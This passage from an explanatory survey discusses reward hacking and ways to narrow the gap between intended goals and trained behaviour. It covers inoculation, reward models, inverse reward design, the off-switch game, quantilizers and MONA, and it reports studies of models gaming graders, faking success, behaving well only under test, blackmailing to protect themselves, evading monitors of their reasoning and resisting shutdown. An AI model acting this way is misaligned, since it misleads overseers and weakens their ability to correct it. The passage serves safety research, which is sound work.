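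Inoculation limits the consequences of a faulty reward without correcting it, and the model still cheats. Inoculation may also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, which then reappears only when something in the context triggers it.

Removing an exploit after a model has learned it can be difficult. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, trained models in four games, each with a loophole. The models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that scored well, and to alter a score they could reach. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, in which case a developer who watched only that would not have noticed the exploits. They transferred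 to other tasks only to a limited extent, but models trained to imitate the original ones also learned them. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were more persistent than those learned through imitation.

### Do the tests exaggerate the problem?

Most of these rates come from tasks that researchers built to be exploitable. An agent's everyday work contains fewer exploitable tasks. Suppose 2% of its everyday tasks have a faulty check and it games 20% of those. A test made up only of tasks with faulty checks would give a rate of 20%, but the agent would game only 0.4% of its everyday tasks. Over a million tasks, that would still produce 4,000 false reports of success.

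Some of the tests are also ambiguous. The sales agent's instructions make the quota its "top priority" and tell it only to "avoid" discounts above 10%. A model that records a sale with a larger discount could be following its instructions as it understands them. Gaming almost disappeared when the instructions firmly prohibited such sales, which suggests that the wording caused some of the original gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some ambiguity may remain, but reply that at least one model seldom gamed in most of the settings, so it was possible to recognise the intended behaviour. The invented summary is also hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

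Tests can also understate the problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few cases in which a model wrote that it might be in a test, but they could read only part of most models' reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some cases after researchers suppressed such remarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

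Recognising a test could also increase gaming. Hacker-Opus misbehaved only when a grader was visible, so it would look worse in a test with an obvious scoring program than in an ordinary conversation. A single average over many kinds of test would hide this difference. Developers of such a model would need to know how often its real work resembles a graded task, which is likely to be often if customers run automatic checks on its code.

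The evidence suggests that standard tests have found too little of the most serious misconduct. Qi and colleagues write that ordinary behavioural evaluations gave little sign that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise misconfigured so that no permitted solution exists.

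## Methods for narrowing the gap

Developers can narrow the gap by improving the reward, limiting how strongly training optimises the agent for it, or influencing which goal the agent learns when several fit the same reward. These methods act on different steps between the intended goal and the agent's behaviour, so fixing one step may not correct a fault at another. For example, better human judgements would not have helped the CoinRun agent, because its reward was already correct.

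### Learning the reward from comparisons

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the two scores determines the probability of each choice. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average over all comparisons of

−log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

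If the two answers have equal scores, this loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss falls to 0.13. When judges disagree, training moves the scores until the predicted share of choices equals the observed share. If three quarters of the judges choose answer A, its lead will be log 3, or about 1.1 points.

A reward model's score measures how often people choose an answer, which differs from the answer's quality whenever many judges make the same mistake. Suppose A is a persuasive but unsound financial plan, B is a sound one, and only one judge in four can spot the fault in A. The reward model gives A a lead of 1.1 points, and a million more comparisons by similar judges would only make that figure more precise. To correct the ranking, the developer would need judges who can check the calculations.

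### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats an existing reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind, not as a definition of the goal in every environment.

Their method needs the written reward, a model of the training environment and a set of possible true rewards, each with a prior probability. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour in training. The probability that w is the true reward is then proportional to

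P(w) · e^(βV(w)) / Z(w)

V(w) is the value under w of the behaviour that training on the written reward produces. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, and β describes how good the designer is at choosing.

Suppose a robot in training can reach its target by crossing either four squares of grass or six squares of dirt. The designer writes a reward of −3 per grass square, −1 per dirt square and 0 for lava, which the training map does not contain. The robot takes the dirt route. Let β = 1, let the only alternative reward be one that leads the robot over the grass, and assign equal prior probabilities to four possible true rewards.

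| Possible true reward | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Probability after seeing the written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −1 | −3 | 0 | 32% |
| Lava is terrible | −1 | −3 | −100 | 32% |
| Lava is wonderful | −1 | −3 | +100 | 32% |
| Grass is no worse than dirt | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4% |

Under each of the first three, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12, so a designer would almost certainly write a reward that leads the agent over the dirt. Under the fourth, the grass route is better, and a designer would write a reward that leads over the dirt only 12% of the time. The written reward is therefore good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava.

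Once deployed, the robot can take a short route over two dirt squares and one lava square, or a long one over eight dirt squares. If it follows the written reward literally, it scores the short route −2 and the long one −8, so it drives into the lava. Averaging over the four possibilities gives the same result, because the very low and very high values for lava cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot pick the route with the best worst case. The short route could be worth −102 and the long one is worth −8, so the robot takes the long one.

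*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in small grid worlds by counting how often the robot entered lava. The robot avoided lava reliably when its inputs identified each type of terrain. It also did well with 50 raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

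A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead. Their method also has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards, which is slow in complicated environments. Like *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), it treats the reward as a weighted sum of features chosen beforehand, and it can't work well if no such sum comes close to the true reward.

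*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) collects more evidence by having the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. The robot then infers a single true reward from all of them. If the designer in the example also wrote a reward for the lava map, and that reward sent the robot the long way round, the probability that lava is terrible would rise above 99%. But the designer would first have to think of lava, which they failed to do in the original example. The method also assumes that the designer's choices in different environments are independent, given the true reward, but someone who misunderstands a task will probably make the same mistake in all of them.

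### An agent that is unsure of its goal

In an assistance game, a person and a robot work to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to learn it from what the person says and does. Stuart Russell favours this approach because uncertainty about the goal can give a robot a reason to accept correction.

He and his colleagues showed this in 2017 with the off-switch game. A robot has a plan with an unknown value U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait for a person who knows U and will stop the plan if U is negative. The expected values of acting and waiting are

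acting: E[U]  waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

If the human allows good plans and switches the robot off before bad ones, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately. For example, if the robot gives its plan a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20, acting immediately has an expected value of 7. Waiting has an expected value of 9 because the human would block the plan in the bad case, so the robot gains 2 by leaving the off-switch alone.

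The main objection is that a wrong prior removes this benefit. Suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 and believes that people mistakenly stop one good plan in 20. Waiting is now worth only 9.5, so the robot expects to do better by preventing the person from stopping the plan. More evidence may not help, because if the robot's prior rules out the true goal, the robot may become confident in the closest wrong one and then treat every order to stop as a mistake.

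It is also unclear how to build such an agent with current methods. The agent needs an explicit model of how people's words and actions relate to what they want, but policy-gradient training does not give a network explicit probabilities over possible goals. A developer can train a language model to ask before it acts, but this learned habit, like any other, may fail out of distribution.

### When the judge knows less than the agent

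All these methods rely on a person who can recognise good behaviour. Christiano examined this assumption in what he called, following Daniel Dewey, the reward engineering problem. An agent A produces a complete record of its behaviour, and a judge H must assign it a reward between 0 and 1 in a way that makes good decisions A's best strategy. Christiano simplified the problem by assuming that H is smarter than A and that A's developers can consult H as often as they like.

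Even this may not be enough. Suppose A must draw an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. H is the better artist but doesn't know which picture A used. A needed to look at only that one, whereas H would have to compare the result with every picture A might have copied. If there are a million and H can check 1,000 of them, H will catch one copy in 1,000.

H could examine how A produced the picture. This is easy if A looked up the original and left a record, but much harder if A memorised it in training and the only trace is in its parameters. Developers could also reward A for explaining its work. But an honest explanation will sometimes lower the score for the work itself, so A would have two conflicting aims.

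Christiano considered two alternatives to direct judgement. One is to have A imitate H. Suppose H stacks blocks quickly and the tower falls 1% of the time, while A is clumsier and its tower always falls at that speed. A ought to stack more slowly, but H never does, so the closest imitation of H is a fast attempt that fails. The other is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers H's reward from H's behaviour. If H always builds a perfect tower, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether a less skilful builder should give up height or stability. The inferred reward must then be used to evaluate A's work, which brings back the problem of the copied picture.

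In practice the agent may be more capable than its judges, so Christiano's version is the favourable case. Gathering more human feedback has a limit, because it helps only with mistakes that people can see. Training on that feedback leaves other mistakes in place or makes them more common.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

If the reward will always have faults, a developer can try to stop the agent from searching hard enough to find them. The KL penalty in language-model training does this by charging the model for moving away from a reference model. Training maximises

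average proxy reward − λ · KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is its proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the old policy's answers by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in their original proportions. No answer can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the old policy. The quantilizer's average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the old policy's, however wrong the proxy is.

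The table compares the two in an invented example. The old policy produces a poor answer half the time (proxy 0, true value 0), an exploit one time in 1,000 (proxy 5, true value −5), and a good answer the rest of the time (proxy 1, true value 1).

| Policy | Poor | Good | Exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| KL penalty, λ = 2 | 37.5% | 61.6% | 0.9% | 0.57 |
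| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 24.9% | 67.7% | 7.4% | 0.31 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 1.9% | 14.1% | 84.0% | −4.06 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.94 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.40 |

A KL penalty strong enough to keep the exploit rare leaves the model only slightly better than before. With a weak penalty, the model mostly uses the exploit, because the exploit's high score outweighs its low starting probability. The quantilizer does better here because the size of the exploit's lead in score doesn't affect how often it is chosen.

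This advantage depends on good answers being common to begin with. If an excellent answer is as rare as the exploit, a quantilizer that makes the answer likely could make the exploit equally likely. A quantilizer that started from human play would seldom have chosen AlphaGo's 37th move. Long tasks also add risk, because if an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as before.

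Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties in training and found that they affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early. The penalties could limit over-optimisation, but they did not produce a better model for the same distance from the starting point. Kwa and colleagues showed that KL penalties can also fail completely when the proxy's errors have heavy tails.

### Approving plans one step at a time

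Some exploits need several steps. Suppose a coding agent first writes the tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward if the program passes. Its program will pass weak tests 95% of the time and thorough ones 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step for reward earned in the second, so the agent learns to write weak tests.

*MONA* (2025), whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes that credit. Training optimises each step only for the reward of that step, which is

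immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. If the overseer gives thorough tests an approval of 0.8 and weak tests 0.3, the agent learns to write thorough tests, and the later pass rate does not affect that choice. The agent can still make sensible long-term plans, but it relies on the overseer's foresight to do so.

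*MONA* uses approval as a form of reward shaping to change which policy training favours, whereas potential-based shaping leaves the best policy for the whole task unchanged. An agent has no reason to learn an opaque strategy that brings reward ten steps later if nobody approves the first step. In the paper's experiments, with language models on two-step tasks and agents in longer grid-world tasks, the method prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training produced.

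An agent trained with approval cannot learn from outcomes that the overseer failed to predict. Ordinary training could discover by trial and error that a strange-looking first step leads to a much better program, while this agent would learn to avoid that step. Silver and Sutton described this limit with their cake recipe. The overseer must also judge each action before seeing how it turns out, since approval based on later results would restore the agent's incentive to manipulate those results.

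Exploits within a single step remain possible. For example, the coding agent could write a special rule for one of the tests in the second step. *MONA* presents this as a good tradeoff because single-step exploits are easier to deal with. That is reasonable for short steps, but an overseer could miss a great deal in a step that produces 10,000 lines of code.

### Rewarding beneficial behaviour

Other methods assume that the reward will be incomplete and try to influence how the agent generalises from it. Minimax-regret training does this by looking for situations where the intended goal and a proxy call for different behaviour. For language models, researchers have tried rewarding good conduct in some situations and testing whether it spreads to others, as misconduct does in emergent misalignment.

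In a 2026 OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried this with 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote difficult conversations in 12 domains, such as medicine, law and engineering, and criteria for scoring the answers. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants brighter lights on 620 working robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change.

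The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model given the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

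In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding exploits in impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence that the training taught more than medical facts, although the model remained far from reliable.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations:

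- When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model showed no significant improvement, so the reward mattered and not just the topics.
- Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused.
- Scores for science, mathematics and programming did not fall.
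- On 16 tests that used data from real users, the model improved on 14, by an average of 3.6 points.

The last result makes it less likely that the model had simply learned to behave well in tests, though the researchers acknowledge that it does not rule this out. Højmark and colleagues found that a late o3 checkpoint kept its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like that would also improve on many of these tests, so it would be useful to measure the grader gap before and after training for beneficial behaviour.

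The researchers also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The model with the added training lost 0.08 points on a general misalignment test, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. Because the second model also lacked ordinary reinforcement learning, the experiment cannot show which part of the training protected the first.

### Examples of conduct and the reasons for it

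*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, compares training that closely resembles a test with training that does not. In the test, Claude works as an agent and discovers that it could protect itself or its assigned goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The training was meant to reduce this misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4, an older model.

| Training data | Size | Misconduct in the test |
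|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, Claude behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, Claude also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action had little effect until the answers also explained why the action was right. Data in which Claude gave advice, without facing a dilemma itself or using tools, worked as well as 28 times as much data from similar scenarios. The quality of the answers also mattered. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

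More importantly, training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misalignment in separate audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on similar scenarios is risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

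They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. A large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. But the researchers do not claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in environments that encourage it, and those environments would still need correct rewards.

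Training against tests can generalise well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, such as deception and flattery, and improve them against several benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Using several benchmarks may have helped, since a narrow trick is less likely to satisfy all of them. People also already knew how to measure these problems.

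Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments, because a model can improve on 44 of 53 tests and still behave badly in a situation that none of them covers. People who investigate incidents mostly see such situations. This is a reason for developers to keep some tests out of training altogether, since only those can show whether an improvement has spread.

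### A harmless outlet for reward hacking

Some reward hacking may survive all of these methods. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a proposal on Redwood Research's blog, Anders and Alex suggest giving the model a fairly harmless motive for reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins, so that faulty rewards strengthen this motive instead of a desire for power or a general habit of misconduct. The motive is named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

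One proposal is to give the model a motive to score well on the current task, according to whatever scoring rule the developer describes. Developers could teach this motive through synthetic documents, example transcripts or the written specification of the model's character. When the model is in use, they would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does.

Guaranteeing a model its score is meant to let even a weak preference for honesty decide what it does. Suppose a model values its score at 1 and honest work at 0.1, and cannot solve a programming task. In training, an exploit is worth 1 and an honest report of failure is worth 0.1, so the model uses the exploit. Once the score is guaranteed, the exploit is still worth 1 but the honest report is worth 1.1, so the model reports the failure. However, if training has reduced the value it places on honest work to zero, the model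 is indifferent between the two and the guarantee has no effect. Anders and Alex regard this as a central uncertainty.

They also list several risks. The model might exploit its rewards earlier and more often, since its developers have drawn attention to scores and said that pursuing them is acceptable. It might associate its skills with scoring and try less hard once the score is guaranteed. A model with one coherent aim could also be better at scheming than one with a collection of bad habits. Finally, a guaranteed score will not stop an exploit that has become a reflex.

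Anders and Alex's proposal tries to change the model's associations beforehand, unlike inoculation prompting, which permits the exploit in the training prompt. Jose and Stastny tried to do this with documents and failed, which is a reason to doubt the proposal, although a new motive might be easier to teach than a new opinion of an old behaviour. Anders and Alex were still running their first experiments when they published the idea.

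### Correcting an agent after deployment

Most of these methods try to make bad decisions rarer. The total harm also depends on how much harm one decision can do and how soon developers can retrain the system, as in Christiano's low-stakes argument. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour and its developers need a week to find a fault and replace the agent. If better training cuts the share of harmful decisions from 1% to 0.1%, the agent still makes 168 harmful decisions in that week. Lowering the stakes would require restricting what the agent can do, and retraining it sooner would require detecting and repairing faults faster.

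Detection may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who monitor its written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity instead.

The agent must also accept correction. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded openness to correction, among other traits, and scores for it improved, but they describe it as a relative weakness of recent models. They tested it in conversations, and an agent that answers well there might still resist correction once it has a long task to finish and access to the computers it runs on. In the off-switch game, an agent has a reason to give way only while it has the right kind of uncertainty about what people want. Operators therefore need to be able to revoke an agent's permissions and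 replace it everywhere it runs, even if it objects, an ability that no choice of reward can give them.
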